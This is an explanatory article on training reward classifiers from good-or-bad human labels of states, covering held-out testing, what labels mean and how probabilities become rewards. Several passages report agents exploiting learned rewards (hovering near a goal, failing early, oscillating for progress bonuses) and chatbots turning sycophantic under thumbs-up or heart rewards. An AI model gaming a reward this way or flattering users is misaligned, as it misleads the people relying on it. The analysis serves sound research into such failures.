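# Learning reward models from good-or-bad human labels of states, and using held-out test sets to decide when they are accurate enough

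## From a judgment about a state to a reward for an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. One way to supply that reward is to show people situations the agent can be in, have them label each one good or bad, and train a classifier to predict their labels. The classifier's output then serves as the reward. Roboticists use this method to teach robot arms to insert memory cards and assemble shelves, and a few companies have tried it on chatbots, with users' emoji reactions as the labels. The usual safeguard is to test the classifier on labels held out of its training, and a large part of the subject is how much such a test can establish.

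### States, actions and returns

For example, a robot arm might have to put a cup on a shelf. A camera takes a picture ten times a second. Each picture, perhaps together with the positions of the arm's joints, is a *state*, which is the agent's situation at one moment as recorded for the model. The arm's next small movement is the *action*. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives each possible action a probability. After every action, the agent receives a new state and a number, the *reward*, which could be 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise.

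Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards in one attempt, with later rewards counting for less. In the standard notation, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out for newcomers, an attempt of $T$ steps has the return

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, averaged over the chance in its own choices and in the world.

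Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.97, the value *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) used for an NVIDIA assembly robot that also acts ten times a second, and suppose the attempt ends once the cup is in place. A policy that places the cup in five seconds earns about $0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$, one that takes ten seconds earns about 0.05, and one that never places it earns 0. The discount therefore favours speed, even though the reward for each state does not depend on it. The sum also connects early actions to later rewards. Closing the gripper around the cup earns 0 at that moment, but no later reward is possible without it. Reinforcement learning algorithms learn this by estimating the return that will follow each action in each state, so a reward of 0 for holding the cup in mid-air does not discourage holding it.

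### Why people learn the reward instead of writing it

A computer game already has a numerical score. Stanford's lecture slides *Learning Rewards* contrast games with robots, dialogue and driving, where no score exists and engineers often use a proxy. The cup task has no score because nobody can write down which pictures show a cup on a shelf. A colour picture shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, a common size in this work, is a list of 49,152 numbers, and the cup in it might be white or blue, turned away from the camera, half hidden behind the gripper, or lit by an evening window.

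Engineers used to get around this with extra hardware. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, list thermal cameras that track a poured liquid, motion-capture rigs that track objects, and accelerometers that detect whether a door has opened. Every new task needs a new rig. Building a second perception system to compute the reward also defeats the purpose if the robot was meant to learn from its own camera.

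A person, however, can see at a glance whether the cup is on the shelf. Singh and colleagues base their method on the fact that judging an outcome is often easier than programming a computer to judge it. But a person cannot judge every state. At ten states a second, an hour of practice produces 36,000 states, and agents that practise in simulation can go through tens of millions. At one second per judgment, labelling a million states would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks.

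The solution is to have people judge a small sample of states and train a model on their judgments to score the rest. A *reward model* is a learned function that gives a state a number, which the policy is trained to maximise. A reward model that learns to predict people's *binary state labels*, 1 for good and 0 for bad, is a *reward classifier*.

### The pipeline

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole procedure on a real robot in enough detail to follow. Its system, HIL-SERL, learned tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard and threading a timing belt over pulleys.

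To collect states, an operator first steers the arm through the task by remote control while the cameras record, for roughly ten runs of ten seconds each. The states are then labeled, typically giving 200 good ones, in which the task is complete, and 1,000 bad ones. Collecting all this takes about five minutes. Johannsmeier and Narang, who follow the same method, have the operator hold down a button while the robot is in a successful position. Every frame recorded with the button down is labeled 1 and every other frame 0, which gives them about 1,500 good and 3,000 bad states per task. They deliberately include near misses among the bad states, such as a memory card that is only partly in or sits in the wrong slot.

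Next, the developer divides the labelled states into three sets. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights to make its outputs match the labels in the *training set* as closely as possible. The developer uses the *validation set* to choose settings and thresholds or to decide when to stop training, but not to update the weights. The developer uses the *held-out test set* only to measure the finished model's errors.

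Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test mostly measures what the model has memorized. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), which trains a reward model on robot failures, avoids this by splitting the data by trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt), so that all examples from one attempt stay in the same set.

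Fitting the classifier is quick. Johannsmeier and Narang take an image network already trained on ordinary photographs, leave it unchanged, and train only a small network on top of it for 100 rounds. Luo and colleagues report that their classifiers generally score above 95% accuracy on evaluation data, and they collect more examples where they find *false positives* (bad states scored as good) or *false negatives* (good states scored as bad). The 95% is less impressive than it sounds if the evaluation data have the same mix of good and bad states as the rest of the data, because a model that labelled every state bad would already reach 83%.

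The policy starts to learn only after the classifier is trained. As the arm practises, the classifier scores each state, and the score becomes the reward. In the NVIDIA version, the reward is 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, and the classifier stays frozen while the policy learns. Luo and colleagues' policies reached a 100% success rate on every task, mostly after one to two and a half hours of practice, while policies that only imitated human demonstrations averaged about 50%. This is strong evidence that a few minutes of labelling can be enough to define a usable reward, but weaker evidence that the classifier would have been enough on its own, since the agent also started from 20 to 30 human demonstrations and, on most tasks, an operator was there to correct the arm when it went wrong.

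### What held-out data are for

Testing on unseen examples comes from ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels and nothing acts on its predictions during training. A large network can memorise its training examples and score perfectly on them but still be useless on anything else, so a developer can learn very little from its training score.

The reasoning behind the test set is short enough to write out. Let $D$ be the distribution of cases the model will meet, meaning which states occur and how often. Write $g(s)$ for the model's verdict on state $s$, and $y$ for the person's. The quantity of interest is the error rate on future cases,

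$$e = \Pr_{(s,y) \sim D}\left[\, g(s) \neq y \,\right].$$

Nobody can compute $e$ directly, but anyone can count mistakes on $n$ labelled test states:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, g(s_i) \neq y_i \,\right],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If the test states come from $D$, and had no influence on $g$, then $\hat{e}$ equals $e$ on average. (How far it strays in a single test depends on $n$.) The training set fails the second condition badly, because the algorithm picked $g$ precisely for making few mistakes there. The validation set fails it mildly. A developer who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck, and that is the reason for a third set.

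The first condition is the *same-distribution assumption*, which requires test cases to come from the same distribution as later cases. No calculation on the test set can confirm it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) retells an old machine learning parable about a classifier built to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographers took the pictures without tanks on a sunny day and the pictures with tanks on a cloudy one. The classifier did extremely well on photographs withheld from training and poorly on new ones, because it had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The story is not a documented experiment, but its logic holds. The withheld photographs came from the same two days as the training photographs, so they had the same link between brightness and tanks.

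The cup classifier can go wrong in the same way. If all the labelled pictures come from one morning in one laboratory with one white cup, a test set taken from them measures only how well the classifier handles that morning. *RoboJev* (2026), a general-purpose judge of whether a robot has succeeded, faces a more demanding test. Its developers hold out two entire tasks and whole recording sessions, and they also test it on laboratories and robots absent from its robot-specific training. This brings the test closer to the conditions of use, but it still relies on the assumption that the next task or laboratory will resemble those held out.

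The assumption that later cases will resemble the test set is less likely to hold for a reward classifier than for a tank detector. A reward classifier's later cases are the states that the policy visits, and training pushes the policy toward states that the classifier scores highly. According to the Stanford slides, the algorithm "may simply find states that the classifier wasn't trained on".

### From happy faces to heart emojis

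Hibbard (2001) proposed an early version of the two-stage design in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines*. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, and designers would then "hard-wire the result of this learning" as the values of far more intelligent machines. Soares objected that such a machine would do best by mass-producing imitations of happy people. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded a different flaw, that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

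Some years after Hibbard's prose sketch, Knox and Stone (2008) built a working system that learned from human approval, called *TAMER*. A person watched a program play the video game Tetris and sent it signals of approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the moves with the highest prediction. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, an order of magnitude faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives a fuller account, which makes clear how this differs from labelling states. The trainer judges an action taken in a state, and has presumably already thought about where that action leads, so the agent maximises the predicted approval for its next action without adding up discounted future rewards. With state labels, the person says only whether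 a situation is good, and the learning algorithm has to work out how to reach it.

Robotics researchers adopted the approach of labeling states. Singh and colleagues gave a robot example images of a finished task, then had a user answer 25 to 75 yes-or-no questions per training run about images the robot had produced. With one to four hours of practice, the robot learned to put a book on a shelf, push a mug onto a coaster and drape a cloth over an object. HIL-SERL and the NVIDIA system, as recent as September 2026, still train a separate classifier for each task.

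Human labels may become unnecessary for building the judge. *TOPReward* (2026) uses no success labels for training. It derives a success score from the probabilities that general vision-language models, which take in images and text, give to answers such as "yes" and "no". On 279 robot attempts, the larger of the two models tested reached a ROC-AUC (the chance that a random success outscores a random failure) of 0.965, compared with 0.930 for a purpose-trained success detector. Somebody still had to label those attempts to measure this, so human labels remain necessary for checking the judge.

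In chat systems, the state is the conversation so far, including the reply being judged. The term fits a little loosely because, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply usually make up a whole attempt, so there is no sequence of states and no discounting. Most reward models for chat learn from people's choices between two replies rather than from good-or-bad labels.

Companies have still tried binary labels, since users provide them for free. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier at Meta on a million replies to predict whether a user would react with a heart, and used the predicted probability as one of three rewards. In a live trial, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. With too much weight, the chatbot also began signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". OpenAI added a reward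 based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists that reward among several changes that likely contributed. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, also at Meta, trained similar classifiers but used two of them only to select examples for further training, and left their use in reinforcement learning as an open question.

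Users leave a heart on about one reply in a thousand, and Han and colleagues counted every reply without one as a 0. Knox and Stone had their program ignore silence, because the trainer might not be paying attention. Both choices are defensible, but they lead a model to learn different things, so anyone who uses the method has to ask what a model learns from its labels. They then have to ask when the model is accurate enough to replace the people who gave the labels, and whether a good score on held-out labels is enough to show that.

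## What a good-or-bad label of a state says

A binary state label is the value of a function $h_s : S \to \{0,1\}$, where $S$ is the set of all states. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) calls this function hidden because the person applies it without writing it down. The function's only input is the state, so the labeler is not judging the action that led to the state, the action that should come next, or whether some other state would have been better.

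Some questions about the robot and cup concern more than a single state, and their answers are other kinds of label. "Was it right to close the gripper just then?" is about an action in a state, so the function needs two arguments, $h_{s,a}(s,a)$. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the answer *binary critique* and attributes its popularity to how little effort it takes from non-experts, who only have to click a plus or minus button. "Did that movement make things better?" is about a *transition*, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. "Was that a good attempt?" is about a whole trajectory. "Which of these two attempts was better?" is a pairwise comparison.

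People can easily slip from one kind of label to another without noticing. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a person label each step of the driving game Car Racing as "good" when the car reached a new patch of road, "unsafe" when it touched grass or kerb, and "neutral" when it stayed on road it had already covered. Whether the car is on grass is a fact about the state, but whether the patch is new depends on where the car has been, which a single picture may not show. The scheme comes from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), whose classifier therefore takes transitions rather than single states as input.

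A label on a whole trajectory has a different weakness, because the learner has to infer which moment earned it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in written solutions to maths problems. The study used a large reward model to label the same solutions both step by step and as a whole, then trained smaller reward models on each set of labels. The step labels gave better models at every amount of data tested. However, the study only used the models to pick the best of many finished solutions, and did not train a policy against them. In text, states and actions are also hard to separate, because the state contains every action taken so far.

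### Three readings of "good"

Suppose everyone agrees that they are labelling states. They can still mean at least three things by "good".

The simplest reading of a good label is that the goal is achieved now. If $G$ is the set of states in which the task is complete, the label is 1 when $s \in G$ and 0 otherwise. The robot systems with a success classifier use this reading. They need a separate classifier for each task because, as Johannsmeier and Narang explain, success looks very different from one task to the next.

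A good label can also mean that the state's prospects are good. In that case, the label is 1 when $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, is above some level the person has in mind. Xiao and colleagues ask for this kind of label, since their operator judges a state by the rewards the player can still obtain from it.

On the third reading, a state is good as long as nothing unacceptable has happened. For example, the cup is unbroken, the car is on the road, or the proof contains no false step.

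On ordinary states the three readings often give the same answer, so a labeller may never notice which one they are using. They separate on harder cases:

| State | Goal achieved now | Good prospects | Nothing unacceptable so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess player a queen and a rook ahead has just given away the rook, and is still winning | Bad | Good | Depends on whether the blunder counts |
| The cup is on the shelf but tipping over the edge | Good | Bad | Good |
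| The robot holds the cup safely and does not move | Bad | Depends on what it does next | Good |

No two columns agree. Three careful people could label these states in three different ways without any of them making a mistake.

A state label cannot show whether the chess position came from a blunder or from good play, because the label depends only on the board and both could lead to the same board. An action label would mark the blunder as bad. The limitation matters little for a chess program, which can still learn that keeping the rook wins more often. It matters more when people care how the agent reached the state. Solutions to maths problems raise the same difficulty, because a false step can still lead to the right answer. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), whether the steps so far are correct and whether the solution will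 succeed could be "orthogonal", meaning that you cannot infer one from the other. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) therefore collects two labels for each step, one for whether it is correct and one for the share of continuations from there that reach the right answer.

The tipping cup is hard to label for two reasons. First, a single frame may not show whether the cup is falling or merely leaning. Xiao and colleagues stack four consecutive frames into each state, which lets a network detect motion. Second, if "bad" begins only when the cup breaks, the warning comes too late to be useful. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest applying the label earlier. For a car near a cliff, they count the states close to the edge as unsafe. That is sensible, but it changes what the label means, because it now describes the car's poor prospects rather than anything unacceptable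 the car has already done.

The motionless robot is a realistic worry. When Kazantzidis and colleagues narrowed the road or sharpened the bends, the car they had trained to put safety first prioritised staying on the road above all else, and sometimes stopped. Its reward was learned from comparisons between clips, with safety given as the reason, rather than from state labels. But a reward of 1 for every acceptable state would encourage stopping more directly, because a car parked in an acceptable state would receive the full reward at every step.

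A state's prospects also depend on who acts from it. A chess position can be winning for a grandmaster and lost for a beginner. The same problem arises when researchers label reasoning steps automatically by having a language model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that such a label measures the ability of the model that writes the continuations, which can fail after a correct step. Human labels can change for a similar reason, and Xiao and colleagues allow for an operator who judges the same state differently as the agent improves. Reddy and colleagues prefer to model the reward instead of the value because a reward describes what the user wants and carries over to an environment with different dynamics. For example, a cup on the shelf is a success for any robot arm, but a cup held by its rim has good prospects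 only if the gripper is strong enough.

### A fixed zero, and no degrees

Comparisons avoid the question of where "good" begins, at a price. The standard model of a comparison, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each state a number $r(s)$ and predicts that a person will prefer $s_i$ to $s_j$ with probability

$$P(s_i \succ s_j) = \sigma\big(r(s_i) - r(s_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

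Adding 5 to every $r(s)$ leaves the difference between any two states' rewards unchanged, so predictions about comparisons stay the same. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies, however many are collected. A classifier trained on binary labels instead predicts $P(y=1 \mid s) = \sigma(r(s))$. Adding 5 would raise a state's predicted probability of being good from 50% to above 99%, which would not fit the labels, so binary labels fix zero at the border between bad and good.

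The reward's zero point matters whenever attempts differ in length. Without discounting, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 50 to the total for a 50-step attempt and 100 for a 100-step attempt, which gives the agent a reason to take longer. Subtracting 1 at every step gives it a reason to end the attempt early, even by failing. If every attempt has the same length, neither shift changes which policy is best.

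An absolute label also has a simpler use, which is to mark behaviour as bad even when it is better than the alternative. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a person comparing two poor clips has no way to say "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" An agent that learns only from such comparisons may settle on poor behaviour, and nothing in the data would show how far it is from what the person wanted.

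A binary label doesn't record differences between states in the same class. A memory card one millimetre short of its slot and a memory card on the floor are both labelled 0. This loss is easy to calculate for automatic labels of reasoning steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to label a step from $K$ sampled continuations. The soft label is the share that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. With $K = 8$, a step from which each continuation has a 10% chance of success gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$, while a step with a 90% chance almost always gets the same label.

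Critics of comparisons sometimes object that each one carries little information, and *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) puts the limit at one bit. Good-or-bad labels have the same limit and usually carry less. With one good state for every five bad ones, as in the memory-card data of the previous section, the average label carries about 0.65 bits, because most labels are "bad" and therefore easy to guess.

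### Neutral, unclear and unsure

Many schemes add a third option, but its meaning varies. In the scheme used by Reddy and colleagues, "neutral" is a judgement that a transition is neither good nor unsafe. Each class $c$ has a fixed reward $R_c$, with $R_{\text{unsafe}} \le R_{\text{neutral}} \le R_{\text{good}}$, and the model's reward is the average of these three rewards, weighted by the predicted probabilities of the classes. This handles the parked car quite well, since safe but useless behaviour can now earn less than progress.

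Lightman and colleagues use "neutral" for ambiguity. Their labellers could choose it for a step that was subtly misleading, or one that was technically valid but a poor suggestion. This let the developers decide later whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative, without asking anyone to label them again. A person who answers "cannot tell" gives no verdict, because the state may be clearly good or clearly bad but the gripper is blocking the view.

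Schemes that merge these meanings produce ambiguous labels. *WildReward* (2026), which scores chatbot replies from what users write next, has one category for "neutral / unclear". A reply goes in this category if the user moves on to the next question, whether the user was indifferent or pleased but silent. The instructions then let the labeller read the reply and raise or lower its rating, so some labels record the user's reaction and others record the labeller's opinion of the reply.

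Xiao and colleagues treat "not sure" as a separate answer and leave those states out of training. This accurately records what the person knows and keeps some guesses out of the training data. But people tend to be unsure when the view is blocked or the outcome is still undecided, and a robot passes through such states every time it grasps something. The classifier has to score these states during policy training, even though it was given no examples of them.

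If the developer also drops unsure cases from the test set, the measured accuracy rises even though the classifier is no better. Suppose labellers are unsure about 150 of 1,000 states, and the classifier is right on 96% of the clear states but only 60% of the unsure ones (judged, say, by a second camera). The measured accuracy is 96%, but accuracy on all 1,000 states is about 91%, so the true error rate is more than double the measured one. A developer can avoid overstating accuracy by reporting how many states the labellers skipped, and by keeping those states for a closer look from another angle.

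### State labels and action labels in two Atari games

In FRESH, Xiao and colleagues collected state labels and action labels separately and tested what each contributed. They chose two Atari games that learning programs of the time played badly. In Bowling, the player uses four actions to position and steer a ball, and the points for knocking down all the pins arrive only at the end of the next turn. Skiing has three actions, and the player only learns at the end of the run how many gates counted. These delays make it hard for an algorithm to tell which action earned the points.

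The agent first played at random to produce 100 trajectories. An operator watched recordings, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and marked the actions as good or bad, and at some moments the state as well. The operator could also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording. The researchers collected 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing before the agent began to learn. After that, the operator gave more labels every 30 games, and the label-predicting network trained again after every 300 new labels. There was roughly one "good" label for every five "bad" ones.

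The network has shared layers that process the image, followed by an *ensemble* of 20 small output networks, called heads. Ten heads predict whether the state is good and ten predict the best action. Each head trains on a different random resample of the labels, so disagreement among the heads suggests that the labels don't clearly determine the answer. The ensemble's confidence is 1 minus the standard deviation of the heads' predictions, and the system ignores predictions with low confidence. The threshold was 0.98 for states, which kept about 85% of the outputs, and 0 for actions, which kept about 97%. The confidence measure for actions is a little odd because it uses the standard deviation of the actions' index numbers. Heads split between actions 1 and 4 produce a lower confidence than heads split between actions 1 and 2, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

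The predictions then supplement the game's own reward $r_e$:

$$r = r_e + 0.2\, r_a + 0.1\, r_s .$$

Here $r_a$ is 1 when the agent takes the action that the network confidently predicts to be best, and $r_s$ is 1 when the next state is confidently predicted to be good; otherwise each is 0. The agent could in principle collect these bonuses by moving in circles, so Xiao and colleagues cancelled them whenever two consecutive states hardly differed.

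FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling over five runs, 21.4% above a human expert. Double DQN, a standard algorithm that uses no human labels, scored 70.5. In Skiing, FRESH scored −4,400, level with the expert. A few hundred or a few thousand initial labels, plus some more during training, were enough for the agent to play both games well, where much longer training had failed.

Xiao and colleagues compared label types only in Bowling. The agent trained with action labels alone did almost as well as the one trained with both action and state labels, and still beat the human expert. With state labels alone, the agent never reached a high score. They conclude that state labels are not enough to guide learning efficiently, and that action labels suit this game better.

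The result is probably right for Bowling, but it does not show that state labels are weak in general. The comparison was uneven because the action bonus was twice the size of the state bonus and the operator labelled states only at some moments. In chess, the amount of data explains a similar gap. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained networks on a strong chess engine's evaluations of either positions or individual moves. Training on moves gave better results until both networks had the same 40 million data points. The advantage then disappeared or slightly reversed, except at ranking the moves in a position.

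An action label in FRESH also contains much more information about what to do than a good-or-bad label of a state. The network that predicts the best action is already a policy, and Xiao and colleagues report its scores when it plays by itself. People can label the best action when there are three or four buttons, but a robot arm moves several joints at once, each over a continuous range, and no operator can say which of those movements was best.

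Robots also provide the counterexample, because Singh and colleagues' robot learned its tasks without any labels of its actions. Its labels meant "the goal is achieved now", which a person can see, whereas in Bowling the operator had to guess how many pins a rolling ball would hit. We cannot tell whether the number of actions, the interpretation of "good" or the size of the bonus made the difference, because the evidence comes from two games with few actions, and only one of the games was used to compare the labels.

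### Two classes or more

Because a state's prospects come in degrees, raters could be given more than two classes to choose from. White and colleagues had one expert, who was also an author, rate short clips of a simulated running robot using between two and eight classes. Three to seven classes gave better policies than two or eight, but this is suggestive at best, with one rater and only three runs for each number of classes. With simulated raters, more classes helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one.

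People seem to want more than two options when they can choose. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight participants rated 100 clips per task using as many classes as they liked. They used between 4 and 12 classes and reported a low workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. However, some participants put only one clip in a class, which gives a model very little to learn from.

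Another objection is that a single label combines several judgments. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan et al., 2026) argues that success labels give too little guidance on long tasks, and that a single overall comparison is ambiguous when one attempt is faster and the other safer. In its method, people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and compare attempts on each. The resulting policies beat those trained on success labels or overall comparisons by 38 percentage points. This large gain is evidence against asking a single question more than against using two classes, because one could also ask several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the table is set, whether anything broke, and whether the knife ever pointed at someone.

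The usual argument for binary labels is that they take little effort to give. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) uses them because they require less from the trainer and make mistakes easier to correct. In a study with 20 people, White and colleagues found that participants gave 14 good-or-bad ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. For the same half hour of work, policies trained on the ratings were about as good as those trained on comparisons, or better.

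Kazantzidis and colleagues found the opposite. Their user took 1.66 seconds per label and about 7 per comparison, yet after the first 20 minutes comparisons produced clearly higher-scoring drivers for the same human time. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their participants labelled different things. White's participants judged whole clips in both conditions, so a rating covered half as much video as a comparison. The Car Racing user labelled individual steps, 49 in each 50-step clip. Neighbouring steps are so alike that each extra label adds little, so fast labels save time only if the states differ enough from one another.

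The better argument for two classes is that they are easier to define. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard statistical model for ordered grades, in which thresholds divide a hidden score into classes. Two classes need one threshold and five need four. The model can learn the thresholds, but labellers still have to apply them consistently. An operator can check "the card is fully in its slot" against a picture, and a second operator can check the first operator's label. The line between "good" and "very good" is much harder to write down. Two classes therefore lose very little information when the label records whether a task is finished. When the label records the robot's prospects of success, the threshold cuts through a continuous range, and a labelling guide should state where, for instance by asking whether the robot would succeed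 from that state in at least half of its attempts.

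## How labels are turned into a reward function

A reward classifier predicts the probability that a person would call a state good, and the developer must choose a formula to convert this probability into a reward. With the same classifier, a robot trained using one formula can learn to put a cup on a shelf, while a robot trained using another can learn to hold the cup just above the shelf indefinitely.

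### Training the network

The network takes in a state $s$ and computes one raw number, $f(s)$, which can be of any size. The sigmoid function squeezes it into a probability, $p(s) = \sigma(f(s))$. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the *binary cross-entropy*, which for $N$ labelled states is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\, y_i \ln p(s_i) + (1-y_i) \ln\big(1-p(s_i)\big) \Big].$$

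Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each state, because $y_i$ is either 1 or 0. For a good state, a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add by far the most. The slope of one state's loss with respect to $f(s)$ is $p(s) - y$. Each update therefore pushes the raw output up on good states and down on bad ones, and pushes harder the further the probability is from the label.

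Because of this loss, the output can also be read as a probability. If the network gives the same output $p$ to a group of similar states, and people label a share $q$ of them good, the average loss on them is $-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = q$. A network that reaches this minimum has good *calibration*, meaning that, for example, 30% of the states it scores at 0.3 are good. But a large network trained on few labels can keep reducing its training loss by pushing every output towards 0 or 1, which makes it overconfident on new states. Calibration also fails when the share of good states in the training data differs from the share the robot will encounter.

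### Lingering near the goal

The simplest formula uses the probability itself as the reward, $r(s) = p(s)$. Suppose the robot is holding the cup just above the shelf, and the classifier wrongly scores this state at 0.3 because the picture resembles a finished task. Suppose also that the attempt ends once the cup is on the shelf, with a final reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays in the hovering state forever earns

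$$0.3\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.3}{1-0.99} = 30,$$

while putting the cup down earns at most 1. The best policy under this reward is never to finish. A time limit of 100 steps helps little, since hovering would still earn about 19. Nor does the error have to be as large as 0.3, because any score above 0.01 is worth more than 1 if the robot can collect it forever. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so a classifier could put every single state on the correct side of 0.5 and still make lingering the better choice.

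*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in imitation learning, where a classifier learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's and its output supplies the reward. In the paper's example, the expert goes from a start through a middle state to a goal, and the reward comes from a common formula that can never be negative. With the paper's values, the direct route earns about 0.77. A route that steps back to the start once before finishing earns about 1.06, even though the backward step earns nothing, because the agent collects the reward for the first step twice.

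Developers usually use a threshold and early termination to stop the agent from accumulating reward by lingering. With a threshold $\kappa$, the reward is 1 if $p(s) > \kappa$ and 0 otherwise, so an agent that stays at a score below $\kappa$, such as 0.3, gets no reward. The attempt ends as soon as the score crosses the threshold, so the agent can get the reward only once per attempt.

Neither remedy is enough on its own. With only a threshold, a bad state scored at 0.9 would earn 1 at every step, for a total of 100, as much as staying in a real success. With only termination, finishing earns reward for only one step while hovering keeps earning it, which is why hovering earned 30 and finishing earned 1. If the attempt had continued after the cup reached the shelf, the finished state would have earned about 100, more than hovering.

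Even with both remedies, the robot can prefer a false positive to a real success, because both earn a reward of 1 and discounting favours whichever comes sooner. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.97, a success after five seconds was worth 0.22, whereas a false positive after two seconds would be worth 0.54.

### Penalties, classes and bonuses

Many systems use the logarithm of the probability instead. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training robots and the predecessor of HIL-SERL, defines the reward as $r(s) = \ln p(s)$. This reward is negative at every step until the classifier is certain of success, so the robot no longer benefits from lingering, but it might benefit from ending the attempt early by failing. If the classifier scores ordinary states at 0.01, the reward is about −4.6 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that succeeds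 after 50 steps has a return of about −182, while one that ends the attempt after five steps by knocking the cup off the table gets about −23. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this *termination bias*. It does no harm if failing cannot end an attempt early.

The table compares five formulas, using a threshold of 0.85 and a discount factor of 0.99.

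| Reward | At $p=0.3$ | At $p=0.99$ | Return from staying at $p=0.3$ forever | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.30 | 0.99 | 30 | Stay near success without finishing |
| $\ln p$ | −1.20 | −0.01 | −120 | End the attempt soon, even by failing |
| $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$ | −0.85 | 4.60 | −85 | Stay where $p$ is above 0.5, leave where it is below |
| 1 above the threshold, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Cross the threshold as soon as possible |
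| 1 above the threshold, otherwise $p-1$ | −0.70 | 1 | −70 | Cross the threshold soon, or else end the attempt |

The last formula comes from *Learning Multimodal Contact-Rich Skills from Demonstrations Without Reward Engineering* (Balakuntala, Kaur and colleagues, 2021), which used it to teach a robot to write, peel and clean. Below the threshold, the reward is never positive, but it is still higher in states that look closer to success, which gives the robot some guidance. *Robometer* (2026) gets the same effect by predicting a reward between 0 and 1 and subtracting 1 at every step before success.

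A reward that is negative at every step also makes results harder to interpret. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that such a reward can produce good behaviour even without expert examples, because on many tasks an agent trained only to end the attempt quickly will complete the task. A policy that finishes quickly is then weak evidence that the classifier learned anything useful. They instead learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an attempt, which most algorithms assume is 0. *Addressing reward bias* argues that this can fail when an attempt may end in several ways and only some of them complete the task.

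Reddy and colleagues weight each class's reward by its probability, so even small risks affect the reward. If "unsafe" is worth −10 and "neutral" 0, a 5% chance of "unsafe" lowers the reward by 0.5, whereas a threshold would ignore it. The values assigned to the classes need as much care as any other reward formula. In an example from RLinf's *Reward Model Guide*, which documents open-source software for training robots, a vision-language model classifies whether a robot is making progress from five frames. The reward is 1 for progress, −0.2 for regress and 0 for an unclear trend. A robot that moves towards its target and back again would therefore gain 0.8 each time, even if the model classified both movements correctly. An optional bonus of 20 for actual success weakens the incentive to do this, but the robot would still gain reward from each repetition.

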